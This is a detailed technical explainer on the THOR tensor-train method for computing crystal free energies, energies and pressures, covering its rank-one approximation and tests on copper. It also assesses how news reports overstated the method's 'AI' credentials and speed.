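# THOR's tests on crystals under pressure and across a phase transition: copper, argon, tin and two alloys

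## What was computed, by whom, and what the 2026 news reports said

THOR (Tensors for High-dimensional Object Representation) is a set of numerical methods and software from Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico for working with very large arrays of numbers. In 2025 a team from the laboratory and the University of New Mexico used these methods to calculate the pressure, energy and free energy of a crystal from the forces between its atoms, an old problem in statistical physics. The team tested the method on compressed copper, compressed solid argon and the change of tin from one crystal form to another. In March 2026 news sites described the result as an AI that solves a century-old problem more than 400 times faster than the usual simulations.

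Those reports all go back to one article, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* by Truong, Nebgen and colleagues (2025). Five of its six authors worked at Los Alamos, including Duc Truong, the lead author, and Boian Alexandrov, who led the project. The sixth, Dimiter Petsev, is a professor of chemical engineering at the University of New Mexico.

### The configurational integral

Take N atoms. Each has three coordinates, so a list **q** of 3N numbers fixes the whole arrangement, and the arrangement has a potential energy U(**q**). At temperature T its relative weight is exp(−U/kT), the Boltzmann factor, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Arrangements of low energy weigh a lot and arrangements of high energy weigh almost nothing. The configurational integral adds up the weights of all possible arrangements:

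$$Z = \int e^{-\beta U(\mathbf{q})}\, d^{3N}q, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{kT}.$$

Josiah Willard Gibbs built the general theory around the partition function Q, which equals Z divided by N! Λ^{3N}. The length Λ depends only on the temperature and the mass of the atoms, so the forces between atoms affect the material only through Z.

The free energy, F = −kT ln Q, is the energy minus temperature times entropy. At a fixed temperature and volume, a material settles into the form with the lowest free energy. In a follow-up on two alloys, *TT-SCHA for Thermodynamics of Binary Alloys*, Alexandrov and Petsev (2026) write the part of the free energy that comes from interactions as −kT ln(Z/V^N), where V is the volume.

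Energy and pressure follow by differentiation. A derivative of Z with respect to β brings down a factor −U inside the integral, so −∂ln Z/∂β is the average of U over all arrangements, each with its Boltzmann weight. Adding the kinetic energy of the atoms gives the internal energy, and a derivative with respect to volume gives the pressure:

$$E = \frac{3N}{2\beta} - \frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial \beta}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{\partial \ln Z}{\partial V}.$$

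Truong and colleagues compute Z at two slightly different temperatures or volumes and divide the change in ln Z by the step. They shrink the step until the result stops changing. For tin they also need the Gibbs free energy per atom, (−kT ln Z + PV)/N, because the stable crystal form at a given pressure is the one with the lower Gibbs free energy.

One crystal is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that a spring of stiffness κ ties each atom to its own lattice site, and that no atom affects any other. The integral then splits into 3N identical one-dimensional integrals, each with a textbook answer, and

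$$Z = e^{-\beta U_0}\left(\frac{2\pi}{\beta\kappa}\right)^{3N/2},$$

where U₀ is the energy with every atom exactly on its site. The average potential energy comes out as U₀ + (3/2)NkT. The stiffness has dropped out. The pressure is another matter: it is −dU₀/dV − (3/2)NkT (dκ/dV)/κ, so it depends on how fast the springs stiffen when the crystal shrinks. A method can get the stiffness quite wrong and still report the right thermal energy, which makes pressure the harder test of the two.

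In a real crystal, moving one atom changes the forces on its neighbors, and at large amplitudes the bonds no longer behave as ideal springs. The integral over all 3N coordinates therefore can't be split into smaller ones, which makes it hard to compute.

### Why a grid fails

The obvious way to compute an integral numerically is to lay a grid over the region, evaluate the function at each grid point and add up the results. With 100 points along each axis, a function of two variables takes 10,000 evaluations and a function of three takes a million. Truong and colleagues calculate that a function of 100 variables, enough to describe only 33 atoms, would take 100^100, or 10^200, evaluations. A computer that performs 10^12 operations a second would need at least 2 × 10^188 seconds, about 4.58 × 10^170 times the age of the universe.

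A coarser grid does not help, because even ten points per axis gives 10^{3N} points in total, as Alexandrov and Petsev note. For the 128-atom cell they use for one of their alloys, that is 10^384. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Grimm, Staat and Eaves observe in *The Integral Decimation Method for Quantum Dynamics and Statistical Mechanics* that it affects many fields besides materials science, and that the usual response in all of them is to avoid the integral and draw samples instead. These three chemists at the University of Colorado Boulder have their own tensor-train method, so the general idea is not unique to Los Alamos. The computation their method requires grows polynomially with the number of dimensions.

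### Potentials, sampling and free energies

Every method discussed here, old or new, needs an interatomic potential, a rule that gives U from the positions of the atoms. It can be a formula with a few adjustable constants or a neural network trained on quantum-mechanical calculations. For copper, Truong and colleagues used a tight-binding formula with constants fitted to measured properties of the metal. For tin, they used a modified embedded-atom formula, in which an atom's energy depends on the electron density that its neighbors supply. For argon, they used a neural network. If the potential misrepresents the material, even an exact value of Z gives inaccurate properties for it. The team compared its results with simulations that use the same potential, not with laboratory measurements, so the comparisons test the integration but not the potential.

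Molecular dynamics avoids computing the integral directly by simulating the motion of the atoms. The program calculates the force on every atom from the potential, moves all the atoms forward by a small time step, typically a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) or less, and repeats this many thousands of times. A thermostat, an extra term in the equations of motion, holds the temperature steady. Over a long enough run, the simulated crystal passes through arrangements in proportion to their Boltzmann factors, so a plain average of the energy or pressure over the run estimates the true value. Monte Carlo simulation instead shifts an atom at random, accepts the move if it lowers the energy, and accepts a move that raises the energy by ΔU with probability exp(−βΔU). This rule uses only the ratio of two Boltzmann factors, so the program doesn't need to calculate Z. Both methods leave statistical noise,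 which falls with the square root of the number of independent samples, so halving the noise takes four times as much computing.

The same convenience becomes a handicap when somebody wants a free energy. One can estimate the average height of a crowd from a sample without learning how many people are in it, and a simulation is in that position with respect to Z. It gives averages over the likely arrangements and no total. The standard remedy, thermodynamic integration, starts from a reference system whose free energy a formula supplies. One mixes the two energies, U_λ = (1 − λ)U_ref + λU, runs a separate simulation at each of several values of λ between 0 and 1, and adds up the results:

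$$F - F_{\mathrm{ref}} = \int_0^1 \langle U - U_{\mathrm{ref}} \rangle_\lambda \, d\lambda.$$

The angle brackets stand for the average in the simulation at that λ. Daan Frenkel and Anthony Ladd introduced the usual version for solids in 1984, using the crystal of independent springs described above as the reference. Alexandrov and Petsev ran ten such simulations for each alloy to get one reference free energy at one temperature. A method that produces Z directly needs none of these simulations, so it could save the most computation on free energies and the phase boundaries that depend on them.

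### From preprint to headlines

Truong and colleagues posted the preprint on 27 May 2025 and filed it only under statistical mechanics. *Physical Review Materials* published the article on 27 August. In the published abstract, they added that the copper and argon calculations were at high pressures, in the gigapascal range (one gigapascal is about 10,000 atmospheres).

News coverage began on 15 September with a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *AI tensor network-based computational framework cracks a 100-year-old physics challenge* (2025). The next day the University of New Mexico (2025) issued nearly the same text under the same title, adding that the collaboration came about when Alexandrov described his team's tensor methods to Petsev, who thought of testing them on the configurational integral. On 12 October SciTechDaily republished the university's text as *AI Breakthrough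 Finally Cracks Century-Old Physics Problem* (2025). Two retellings followed in March 2026. Machine Herald's *Los Alamos THOR Framework Uses Tensor Networks* (2026), whose byline names a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, appeared on the 19th, and Intelligibberish's *THOR AI Solves 100-Year-Old Physics Problem 400x Faster* (2026) appeared on the 26th.

The two March 2026 reports contain no results beyond those in the 2025 article. They cover the same three materials and give the same factor of 400, and the calculations they describe were at least ten months old. The two sites added only commentary, some of it useful. Intelligibberish reported that the THOR code is on GitHub under a permissive open-source license, in Fortran, MATLAB and Python versions. It also guessed that a technique that works for copper, argon and tin will probably generalize well. The first new result came in November 2026,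 when Alexandrov and Petsev reported that, contrary to this guess, the 2025 method does not reliably give the pressure for ordered alloys.

### The claims

Nearly everything in the coverage comes from a few sentences that Los Alamos National Laboratory published in September 2025. The table shows the laboratory's wording of each claim next to the relevant calculations in the article.

| Claim | Wording in the release | What the 2025 article has on it |
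|---|---|---|
| Extreme pressures | "noble gases at high pressure, like argon in crystalline state" | Energy and pressure of copper and argon, at three densities each |
| Phase transitions | "tin's solid-solid phase transition" | The boundary between two crystal forms of tin |
| Mechanical properties | "central to determining the thermodynamic and mechanical properties of materials" | Nothing |
| Speed | "more than 400 times faster" | One pair of computing times, for tin |
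| Accuracy | "without loss of accuracy" | Comparisons with molecular dynamics on the same potentials |
| Running time | "in seconds rather than thousands of hours" | "Seconds" in the abstract; about 5 core-hours for tin in the text |

(A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour.)

Some of the wording in the news reports is imprecise. The phrase "extreme pressures" comes from Alexandrov, who used it to describe where the integral is hard to evaluate; the laboratory gave no figure for the pressures that the calculations reached. The line about mechanical properties describes the general uses of configurational integrals and partial differential equations. Truong and colleagues calculated no elastic constants or strengths in 2025, and they solved no partial differential equations. Alexandrov and Petsev reported elastic constants for the two alloys in November 2026, but they used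 a substantially revised method. Machine Herald wrote that all three sets of calculations took seconds, but those for tin took 5 core-hours.

Truong says in the release that the work replaces "century-old simulations and approximations" with a first-principles calculation. The integral is more than a century old, but computer simulation of atoms dates from the 1950s. People who build potentials also use "first-principles" more strictly. Shaw (2026), in *Highly accurate first-principles models of molecular interactions*, reserves it for potentials derived only from quantum-mechanical data, a standard the argon network meets and the copper formula does not. Truong seems to have meant that the method evaluates Gibbs's integral itself instead of using sampling to avoid computing it, and in that sense "first-principles" is fair.

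### What "AI" refers to

Neither "THOR" nor "AI" appears in the 2025 article. The Los Alamos release introduced the name "THOR AI", and Alexandrov and Petsev, looking back at the method in 2026, call it "direct TT-cross". The laboratory also applies the "AI" label to other tensor software. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Unsupervised AI for Big-Data Analytics* presents a family of data-analysis packages as SmartTensors AI. The "AI" label therefore reflects the laboratory's branding of this line of work more than anything particular to crystals.

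The article uses machine learning only for the argon potential, a neural network of a type called HIP-NN (Hierarchically Interacting Particle Neural Network). The team trained it on 425 quantum-chemical calculations of small groups of argon atoms. The copper and tin potentials are conventional formulas.

THOR does the integration with numerical linear algebra. It writes the table of Boltzmann factors as a tensor train, a chain of small arrays with one for each coordinate, and builds the chain from a small number of the table's entries. This step uses no training data and trains no neural network. Retellings have blurred this. For example, aivancity's *THOR AI*, an undated piece from a French school of AI, credits machine learning with spotting the natural symmetries of materials, but the researchers put the symmetry in themselves. In a face-centered cubic crystal such as copper, all atoms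 are equivalent and the three axes are interchangeable, so they compute a single one-dimensional sum and reuse it for all 3N coordinates. The argon calculation does use a neural network, but the molecular dynamics runs it was compared with used the same one, so any time saved comes from the linear algebra.

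## How the method turns the integral into one-dimensional sums

A grid with 100 points for each of the 99 coordinates of 33 atoms has 10^198 points. Truong and colleagues set up this kind of grid but evaluate the Boltzmann factor at only a tiny fraction of the points. They can do so because a crystal's Boltzmann factor is close to a product of functions that each depend on one coordinate. The method's accuracy depends on how close the factor is to such a product.

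### From a grid to a chain of small matrices

For each coordinate, the team takes an interval centered on the value that the coordinate has in the perfect crystal. They place n grid points on it and give each point a weight w, as in any rule for numerical integration. The values of the Boltzmann factor on this grid form a table F with one index for each coordinate (a tensor, in the language of the field), and the integral becomes a sum over the whole table:

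$$Z \approx \sum_{\text{all entries}} F(i_1, \ldots, i_{3N}) \prod_{k=1}^{3N} w_{i_k}.$$

Suppose F were a product, g₁(i₁) g₂(i₂) and so on. The sum of g₁(i₁)g₂(i₂) over both indices equals the sum of g₁ times the sum of g₂, and the same holds for any number of indices. The huge sum would then reduce to the product of 3N short ones, with 9,900 terms in total for 33 atoms and 100 points per coordinate.

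Few functions split so neatly. A tensor train allows for some coupling by replacing each number g_k(i_k) with a small matrix G_k(i_k):

$$F(i_1, \ldots, i_{3N}) \approx G_1(i_1)\, G_2(i_2) \cdots G_{3N}(i_{3N}).$$

The first matrix is a single row and the last a single column, so the product is an ordinary number. The rank is the size of the matrices where two neighbors in the chain meet. Each index still appears in only one matrix, so the sums still separate:

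$$Z \approx R_1 R_2 \cdots R_{3N}, \qquad R_k = \sum_{i} w_i\, G_k(i).$$

At rank r, each R_k takes about nr² multiplications, and the total grows in proportion to the number of atoms. The method is efficient only if r stays small.

What sets the rank is the coupling between coordinates. Take two coordinates whose energy contains a term −cx₁x₂. The Boltzmann factor then contains

$$e^{\beta c x_1 x_2} = 1 + \beta c\, x_1 x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta c)^2 x_1^2 x_2^2 + \cdots$$

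Each term is a function of x₁ times a function of x₂, and the rank is roughly the number of non-negligible terms. The rank is one when x₁ and x₂ are uncoupled and can be large when they are strongly coupled. The same reasoning applies to any cut that divides the coordinates of a long chain into a left and a right group. Alexandrov and Petsev describe the rank across a cut as the number of independent couplings between the two sides.

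### Building the chain from a few entries

The standard way to find a tensor train starts from the complete table, which is too large to store here. TT-cross, which Ivan Oseledets and Eugene Tyrtyshnikov published in 2010, needs only selected entries. *SeeMPS* (2026), a paper on a software library for tensor trains, describes the method as treating the function as a black box and evaluating it at chosen points.

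It is easiest to see how this works for a matrix A. Pick r rows and r columns. Call the columns C, the rows R, and the r × r block where they cross S. The cross approximation is

$$A \approx C\, S^{-1} R, \qquad \text{or for } r = 1: \quad A_{ij} \approx \frac{A_{iq}\, A_{pj}}{A_{pq}},$$

where p is the chosen row and q the chosen column. The formula reproduces the chosen rows and columns exactly, and if A really has rank r and S has an inverse, it reproduces everything else too. The entries of S are the pivots. For an M × N matrix, the storage falls from MN numbers to roughly r times the larger of M and N, according to *Tensor cross interpolation approach for quantum impurity problems* (2025).

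For a table with 3N indices, the method applies the cross formula repeatedly, one index at a time. It first lays the table out as a matrix, with i₁ labeling the rows and all the other indices together labeling the columns, and applies the formula. Each row the formula keeps is itself a table with one index fewer. The method lays these tables out as a matrix in the same way, with i₂ on one side, and continues until only fibers remain. A fiber is a list of n entries along one coordinate with all the others fixed.

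A poor choice of pivots can make S nearly singular, and its inverse then contains huge numbers that amplify small errors. Under the maximum-volume rule, S is therefore the block whose determinant has the largest absolute value, called its volume. Alexandrov and Petsev note in their supplement that no entry is then off by more than (r + 1)σ. Here σ, the largest singular value that a rank-r approximation has to leave out, measures how much of the matrix lies beyond rank r.

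Finding the best block is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast way to do it for large tables, and working programs use shortcuts. The program that *Learning Feynman Diagrams with Tensor Trains* (2022) describes starts with a single pivot. It then moves along the chain, compares the train with the true function on two-dimensional slices through the existing pivots, and adds pivots to reduce the error.

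### Why the search misses the peak

This kind of search suits a function that varies gently over its whole domain. The Boltzmann factor of a crystal is close to zero almost everywhere and has a sharp peak at the perfect lattice. Thirty-three atoms have 99 coordinates. Even if half of each coordinate's interval gave an appreciable value, only one entry in 2^99 (about 6 × 10^29) would lie in the right half for all of them. A search that starts away from the peak finds only entries near zero in the slices it checks. The train matches those entries well, so the program does not detect that it has missed the peak.

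*Inchworm tensor train hybridization expansion quantum impurity solver* (2025), a paper on electrons in solids, also describes this problem. It calls it the ergodicity problem and attributes it to the algorithm's local pivot updates. It gives an example function for which the standard algorithm always misses the value at one corner of the grid. One known remedy is to add pivots found by a global search. The paper proposes adding random noise during the construction, which requires almost no extra computation.

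Truong and colleagues also point out that, for crystals, a fiber that runs close to the peak can still miss it if the grid doesn't line up with the lattice. They write that standard TT-cross often gives undesirably high ranks or large errors on the Boltzmann factor.

The method skips the search because the location of the peak is known in advance for a crystal. Every interval is centered on a perfect-lattice value, so the perfect crystal has the same index in every coordinate. Entries whose indices are all equal, F(i, i, …, i), form the super-diagonal of the table. One step along the super-diagonal moves every atom by the same small amount in x, y and z, so the whole crystal shifts rigidly and the distances between atoms and the energy stay the same. Every entry on the super-diagonal therefore equals the peak value f̄ = exp(−βU₀), where U₀ is the energy of the perfect lattice.

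For rank one, the block is 1 × 1 and its determinant is the entry itself. The pivot under the maximum-volume rule is therefore the largest entry in the table, which is the one for the perfect crystal.

### The rank-one formula

Let f_k be the fiber through the peak along coordinate k. It holds the n values of the Boltzmann factor when coordinate k runs over its grid and all the other coordinates keep their perfect-lattice values. Each of the 3N − 1 cross steps divides by the pivot once, which gives

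$$F(i_1, \ldots, i_{3N}) \approx \frac{1}{\bar f^{\,3N-1}} \prod_{k=1}^{3N} f_k(i_k), \qquad Z \approx \frac{1}{\bar f^{\,3N-1}} \prod_{k=1}^{3N} \Big( \sum_{i} w_i\, f_k(i) \Big).$$

The formula is easier to read in terms of energies. Write ΔU_k(x) for the energy needed to move coordinate k by a distance x while everything else stays put. The powers of f̄ then cancel except for one, and

$$Z \approx e^{-\beta U_0} \prod_{k=1}^{3N} I_k, \qquad I_k = \int e^{-\beta\, \Delta U_k(x)}\, dx.$$

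Crystal symmetry removes most of the remaining computation. When all atoms are equivalent, the method needs only the three fibers of a single atom, and the product becomes (I_x I_y I_z)^N. In face-centered cubic, body-centered cubic and diamond crystals, the three axes are also interchangeable, so it needs only one fiber and the product becomes I_x^{3N}.

To calculate Z for copper at one temperature and volume, THOR therefore only has to move one atom along one axis to n positions, calculate the crystal's energy at each, add up the n weighted Boltzmann factors, and raise the sum to the power 3N. This simplicity accounts for much of the method's speed.

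### The rank-two formula

For rank two, the team takes a second point on the super-diagonal: the same perfect crystal, shifted rigidly so that every coordinate increases by δ. Let j₁ be the grid index of the original position and j₂ that of the shifted one. At the cut after coordinate k, the 2 × 2 block is

$$S^k = \begin{pmatrix} F(j_1 \ldots j_1,\; j_1 \ldots j_1) & F(j_1 \ldots j_1,\; j_2 \ldots j_2) \\ F(j_2 \ldots j_2,\; j_1 \ldots j_1) & F(j_2 \ldots j_2,\; j_2 \ldots j_2) \end{pmatrix},$$

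where the comma separates the first k coordinates from the rest. Both diagonal entries describe a perfect crystal and equal f̄. The off-diagonal entries describe a crystal in which part of the atoms' coordinates have shifted by δ and the rest have not. This costs energy, so these entries are smaller. If the Boltzmann factor is very steep, they are close to zero and the determinant is close to f̄². No other 2 × 2 block can do better, since no entry of the table exceeds f̄ and none is negative.

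The matrices of the train follow the same pattern. For a coordinate k in the middle of the chain, G_k has four fibers. In each fiber, coordinate k runs over its grid, while the coordinates before it are fixed at one of the two positions and those after it at one of the two. The inverse of S^k goes between G_k and G_{k+1}, and the summation works as before. Truong and colleagues add that taking r points on the super-diagonal extends the construction to any rank r.

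They also write that in cubic crystals the blocks S^k are all identical, as are the matrices G_k except the two at the ends. This can be only approximately true, because shifting half the crystal against the other half takes more energy than shifting one atom against the rest. The off-diagonal entries therefore depend on where the chain is cut.

The size of δ is a more serious issue. If the two positions were so far apart that the mixed arrangements had no weight, the rank-two sum would split into two rank-one results, one for each position of the crystal. These are equal by symmetry, as long as the grid covers both peaks, so Z would double. That adds ln 2 to ln Z and leaves the energy and the pressure unchanged. Any improvement in those two quantities has to come from the mixed arrangements, which carry weight only if δ is comparable to the distance that atoms vibrate. The steepness that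 makes the block nearly optimal therefore leaves the second point with almost nothing to add. Truong and colleagues do not state which δ they used for argon, the one material in their article that needed rank two.

### What rank one leaves out

The rank-one formula varies one coordinate at a time, holding the atom's other two coordinates and all other atoms at their lattice sites. The shape of each one-dimensional well comes from the full interatomic potential, including its departure from an ideal spring at large amplitude. The formula omits correlated motion. In a real crystal, an atom that moves to the right pushes its neighbor to the right. Moving thousands of atoms together in a long sound wave takes little energy, whereas an atom that moves alone against fixed neighbors meets more resistance.

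For small vibrations in a cubic crystal, the result is the Einstein crystal, the model of independent springs that Frenkel and Ladd used as their reference for free energies. The spring stiffness is the force constant for moving one atom while all the others are fixed. The rank-one formula is exact for an Einstein crystal because its Boltzmann factor is a true product.

The formula is closer still to a model that John Lennard-Jones and A. F. Devonshire published in 1937. In their cell theory, as Magee and Wilding describe it in *The Lennard-Jones-Devonshire cell model revisited*, each particle moves independently in its own cell around a lattice site. Its neighbors enter only through the energy E(**r**) that the particle has at position **r** in the cell. The central quantity is the free volume,

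$$v_f = \int_{\text{cell}} e^{-[E(\mathbf{r}) - E_0]/kT}\, d^3r,$$

where E₀ is the energy at the lattice site. The free energy contains −NkT ln v_f, so the partition function contains the Nth power of v_f. Replace v_f with I_x I_y I_z and this is the rank-one formula for a crystal of identical atoms. Lennard-Jones and Devonshire let the particle move in all three directions at once, so in that respect their model assumes less. On the other hand, they spread the nearest neighbors evenly over a sphere to make the integral manageable, whereas Truong and colleagues keep every neighbor in its place. A variant that also holds the neighbors at their actual lattice sites goes back to Henry Eyring and Joseph Hirschfelder, as *Single-Speed Molecular Dynamics of Hard Parallel Squares and Cubes* (2009) recounts.

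The fixed cage in cell models is only a first approximation, because the atoms that form the cage also move within cages of their own, as *Computers and Liquid State Statistical Mechanics* explains. For crystals of hard spheres, cell theory gives a quick estimate of the free energy but significantly underestimates the pressure, according to the review *Colloidal Hard Spheres* (2023).

At rank one, the 2025 method is essentially an old approximation with a modern interatomic potential, a connection that Truong and colleagues do not mention. The tensor train makes it possible to improve on this approximation, since a higher rank can in principle include the correlations that rank one leaves out.

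### Two coupled atoms

A small example, which comes from none of these papers, shows what the approximation does to each property. Two atoms of unit mass move along a line. A spring of stiffness k ties each to its own site, and a spring of stiffness c joins them:

$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}k x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}k x_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}c\,(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The exact integral follows from the two natural vibrations. When the atoms move together, the joining spring does not stretch and the stiffness is k. When they move in opposite directions, the stiffness is k + 2c. In the rank-one formula each atom moves while the other stays at its site, so both springs resist it and the stiffness is k + c for both atoms:

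$$Z_{\text{exact}} = \frac{2\pi}{\beta\sqrt{k(k+2c)}}, \qquad Z_{\text{rank 1}} = \frac{2\pi}{\beta(k+c)}.$$

With k = c = 1, the exact value is 2π/(β√3) and the rank-one value is 2π/(2β). The free energy is −kT ln Z (the k in kT is Boltzmann's constant), so the rank-one free energy is too high by kT ln(2/√3), or 0.144 kT. In any crystal with ideal springs, the rank-one free energy is at or above the exact one, because the determinant of a stiffness matrix never exceeds the product of its diagonal entries (Hadamard's inequality).

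The energy, however, is exact. Both expressions for Z are a constant divided by β, so −∂ln Z/∂β equals kT for both. The crystal of independent springs gave the same ½kT of potential energy for each coordinate. This rule, called equipartition, also holds when springs connect the atoms to each other.

The pressure lies in between. Suppose that k falls as 1/V and c as 1/V² as the crystal expands. Differentiating ln Z with respect to volume at k = c = 1 then gives a thermal pressure of (4/3)k_BT/V for the exact Z and (3/2)k_BT/V for rank one, an error of 12.5%. If k and c changed in the same proportion, the two pressures would agree, but the rank-one free energy would still be off by 0.144 k_BT.

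The rank-two formula can reduce the error in the free energy from 0.144 kT to 0.079 kT when both atoms are shifted by a δ of about twice the typical vibration. The improvement disappears for much smaller or larger shifts. The comparison with a real crystal is rough, because springs tie these atoms to their sites, so shifting both together raises the energy.

The accuracy of rank one also depends on the choice of coordinates. If one uses the sum and the difference of x₁ and x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂, the energy has no coupling term and rank one becomes exact. Every crystal with ideal springs has such coordinates, called its normal modes. Truong and colleagues use the ordinary x, y and z axes, where all atoms look alike and one fiber can represent the rest, but in these coordinates the rank-one approximation leaves out the coupling.

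The same pattern appears in a realistic model of ordered nickel-aluminum (NiAl), a crystal in which the two elements occupy interlocking sublattices. Alexandrov and Petsev proved that for ideal springs one can calculate the energy of each sublattice separately and add the results, but that this fails for the pressure. In a 128-atom cell at 100 K, the coupling between the sublattices contributes −2.88 meV per atom to the free energy, about a third of kT. It adds 0.095 GPa to the pressure, about 14% of the total from molecular dynamics, and nothing to the energy. Neglecting the coupling makes the pressure too low here, whereas it made the pressure too high in the two-atom example. Their tests of the 2025 method on two alloys at rank one also gave good energies but unreliable pressures.

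Agreement with molecular dynamics in the energy is therefore weak evidence that the integration works. Both methods take the lattice energy U₀ from the same potential, so beyond confirming U₀, the comparison tests only the departures from ideal springs. The pressure also includes a part, −dU₀/dV, that comes directly from the potential. In a strongly compressed crystal, this part can make up most of the pressure, so a small percentage error in the total can hide a much larger one in the thermal part. The free energy is the most demanding test of the three because it depends on the size of Z and not only on how Z changes.

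### One known crystal structure

The method assumes that the Boltzmann factor has a single dominant peak at a known location. Strictly speaking, there are N! equal peaks, because any atom could occupy any site. The extra peaks don't affect the result, because swapping identical atoms changes nothing physical and the factor N! cancels the one in the partition function.

The main restriction is that the user has to supply the crystal structure, because the grid, the pivots and the single fiber all depend on it. To study a change from one crystal form to another, the user has to run the calculation separately for each form and compare the free energies. The calculation cannot find a structure that the user did not include. A liquid has no fixed sites on which to center a grid, and an atom that hops into a vacant site leaves the peak.

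Two other groups have applied tensor networks to particles without assuming a fixed lattice. Johnson, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Networks for Liquids in Heterogeneous Systems*, calculated how the particles of a simple liquid arrange themselves in bulk and between two plates. They solved equations for pairs of particles, which avoided the full integral over all particles. Functions of the distance between two particles compressed well when the links of the chain stood for spatial directions or length scales, but hardly at all when each particle had its own link. Park, Begušić and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics in continuous space with tensor network methods*, replaced the list of particle coordinates with a plane divided into small cells, each either empty or holding one hard disk at one of 36 positions, and built the network from the cells. For a fixed network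 rank, the computation needed for the absolute free energy grew in proportion to the size of the system. At high density, the disks formed a crystal that the researchers had not put in. So far, this method covers only two dimensions and short-range forces.

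## Copper at three densities

Copper is a good first case for the rank-one formula because the symmetry of its face-centered cubic lattice leaves only one fiber to compute. Its crystal structure is also not in doubt, since Liu, Song and colleagues (2016) note in *Validation for equation of state in wide regime* that static compression to 190 GPa shows no change in it.

Truong and colleagues calculated the internal energy and pressure of copper at 8.94, 9.21 and 9.49 g/cm³ over a range of temperatures, and compared the results with molecular dynamics. Ordinary copper at room temperature has the lowest of these densities. At the other two, the lattice is about 1% and 2% shorter along each axis.

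### The potential and the reference simulations

The team described the forces in copper with a second-moment tight-binding potential. The energy of atom i, as given in LAMMPS's *pair_style smatb command*, a manual page of the simulation program that the team used, is

$$E_i = \sum_j A\, e^{-p\,(r_{ij}/R_0 - 1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\sum_j \xi^2 e^{-2q\,(r_{ij}/R_0 - 1)}}.$$

Here r_ij is the distance to neighbor j and R₀ is the nearest-neighbor distance. The first sum is the repulsion between pairs of atoms. The square root is the bonding energy, which comes from electrons hopping between neighboring atoms. Hopping spreads the electrons' energy levels into a band, and a wider band binds the metal more strongly. Because the width grows only as the square root of the number of neighbors, an atom with 12 equal neighbors is bound about 3.5 times as strongly as an atom with one. Each new neighbor therefore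 weakens the existing bonds, so the energy is not a sum over pairs. Beyond an inner cutoff distance, LAMMPS brings both terms smoothly to zero.

Cleri and Rosato (1993), in *Tight-binding potentials for transition metals and alloys*, published sets of the constants A, ξ, p, q and R₀ for a range of metals. According to *Anomalous inter-layer atomic transport and the low-temperature amplification of surface instability*, a paper on aluminum surfaces, they fitted these constants to the measured cohesive energy, lattice parameter, bulk modulus and elastic constants. The bulk modulus measures resistance to compression, so the fit largely fixes how the model crystal responds to slight compression. Truong and colleagues cite Cleri and Rosato in their main text but a 1989 paper by Rosato, Guillopé and Legrand in their appendix, and they do not list the values, so anyone repeating the test would have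 to find out which set they used.

The team ran the reference simulations on a 4 × 4 × 4 block of face-centered cubic cells with periodic boundaries. The block has 256 atoms and 768 coordinates if the cells are the usual cubic ones, with four atoms each. Each simulation ran at constant volume and temperature, with a Nosé–Hoover thermostat, for 20,000 steps of 0.2 femtoseconds.

The 20,000 steps of a run total only 4 picoseconds, and the team mentions no separate settling period for copper. Copper's fastest vibrations take about 0.14 picoseconds, so a run covers about 30 of their periods and fewer periods of the slower vibrations. In a nearly harmonic crystal with 768 coordinates, the thermal part of the potential energy fluctuates by about 5%. Averaging over a few tens of independent snapshots would reduce the noise to roughly 1%. At 300 K this is about 0.4 meV per atom, so the reference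 cannot be used to detect errors much smaller than that.

### Energy and pressure from small differences

The team obtained the energy and the pressure from differences between nearby values of ln Z:

$$E \approx \frac{3N}{2\beta} - \frac{\ln Z(\beta+\Delta\beta) - \ln Z(\beta)}{\Delta\beta}, \qquad P \approx \frac{\ln Z(V+\Delta V) - \ln Z(V)}{\beta\,\Delta V}.$$

A change of temperature alters only the Boltzmann weights, so a program can reuse the energies already calculated along the fiber if the grid is wide enough for the hottest case. A change of volume moves every lattice site and requires a new fiber. In principle, two fibers are enough for a curve of pressure against temperature at one density. With 100 grid points, that would take 200 energy evaluations, whereas molecular dynamics takes 20,000 steps for each temperature. The article gives no computing time for copper beyond the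 general "seconds" in its abstract.

Truong and colleagues found Δβ and ΔV by trial and do not report the final values. The volume step should be small because the difference formula gives the average pressure between V and V + ΔV, which is lower than the pressure at V by about ½K ΔV/V, where K is the bulk modulus. KnowledgeDoor's *Isothermal Bulk Modulus* lists K as 137 GPa for copper at room temperature, so a 1% step would make the pressure about 0.7 GPa too low, and a 0.01% step about 0.007 GPa too low. If the step is far too small, the two values of ln Z are nearly equal and rounding errors dominate their difference. In their later work on alloys, Alexandrov and Petsev used volumes 1% above and 1% below the one of interest, which cancels the leading error.

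### Agreement on a plot

Truong and colleagues plot energy and pressure for copper at each density, comparing rank one, rank two and molecular dynamics. They describe both ranks as in excellent agreement with the simulations and conclude that copper requires only rank one. They give no numerical errors for copper. Neither the text nor the caption states the temperature range, so it has to be read from the plot's axis.

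The match between ranks one and two is weaker evidence than usual that rank one is accurate, because a second pivot at a large shift δ leaves the energy and pressure unchanged whether or not it is. The team gives no value of δ for copper.

Because of equipartition, the energy comparison tests little beyond how the atoms' vibrations differ from those of ideal springs. The pressure comparison is more informative, but how much more depends on where the pressure comes from.

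### From density to pressure

The highest density is 6.15% above normal. Multiplying that increase by copper's bulk modulus of 137 GPa gives a rough pressure of 8.4 GPa. The true pressure is somewhat higher because copper stiffens as it is compressed.

Kraus, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic compression of copper to over 450 GPa*, provide a measured curve. They used magnetic pulses from the Z machine at Sandia National Laboratories to compress copper samples 2.4 to 3 mm thick without a shock, and derived the relation between pressure and density at 298 K. Their fit is

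$$P = 3K_0\,\frac{1-x}{x^2}\,\exp\!\left[a(1-x) + b(1-x)^2 + c(1-x)^3\right], \qquad x = \left(\frac{\rho_0}{\rho}\right)^{1/3},$$

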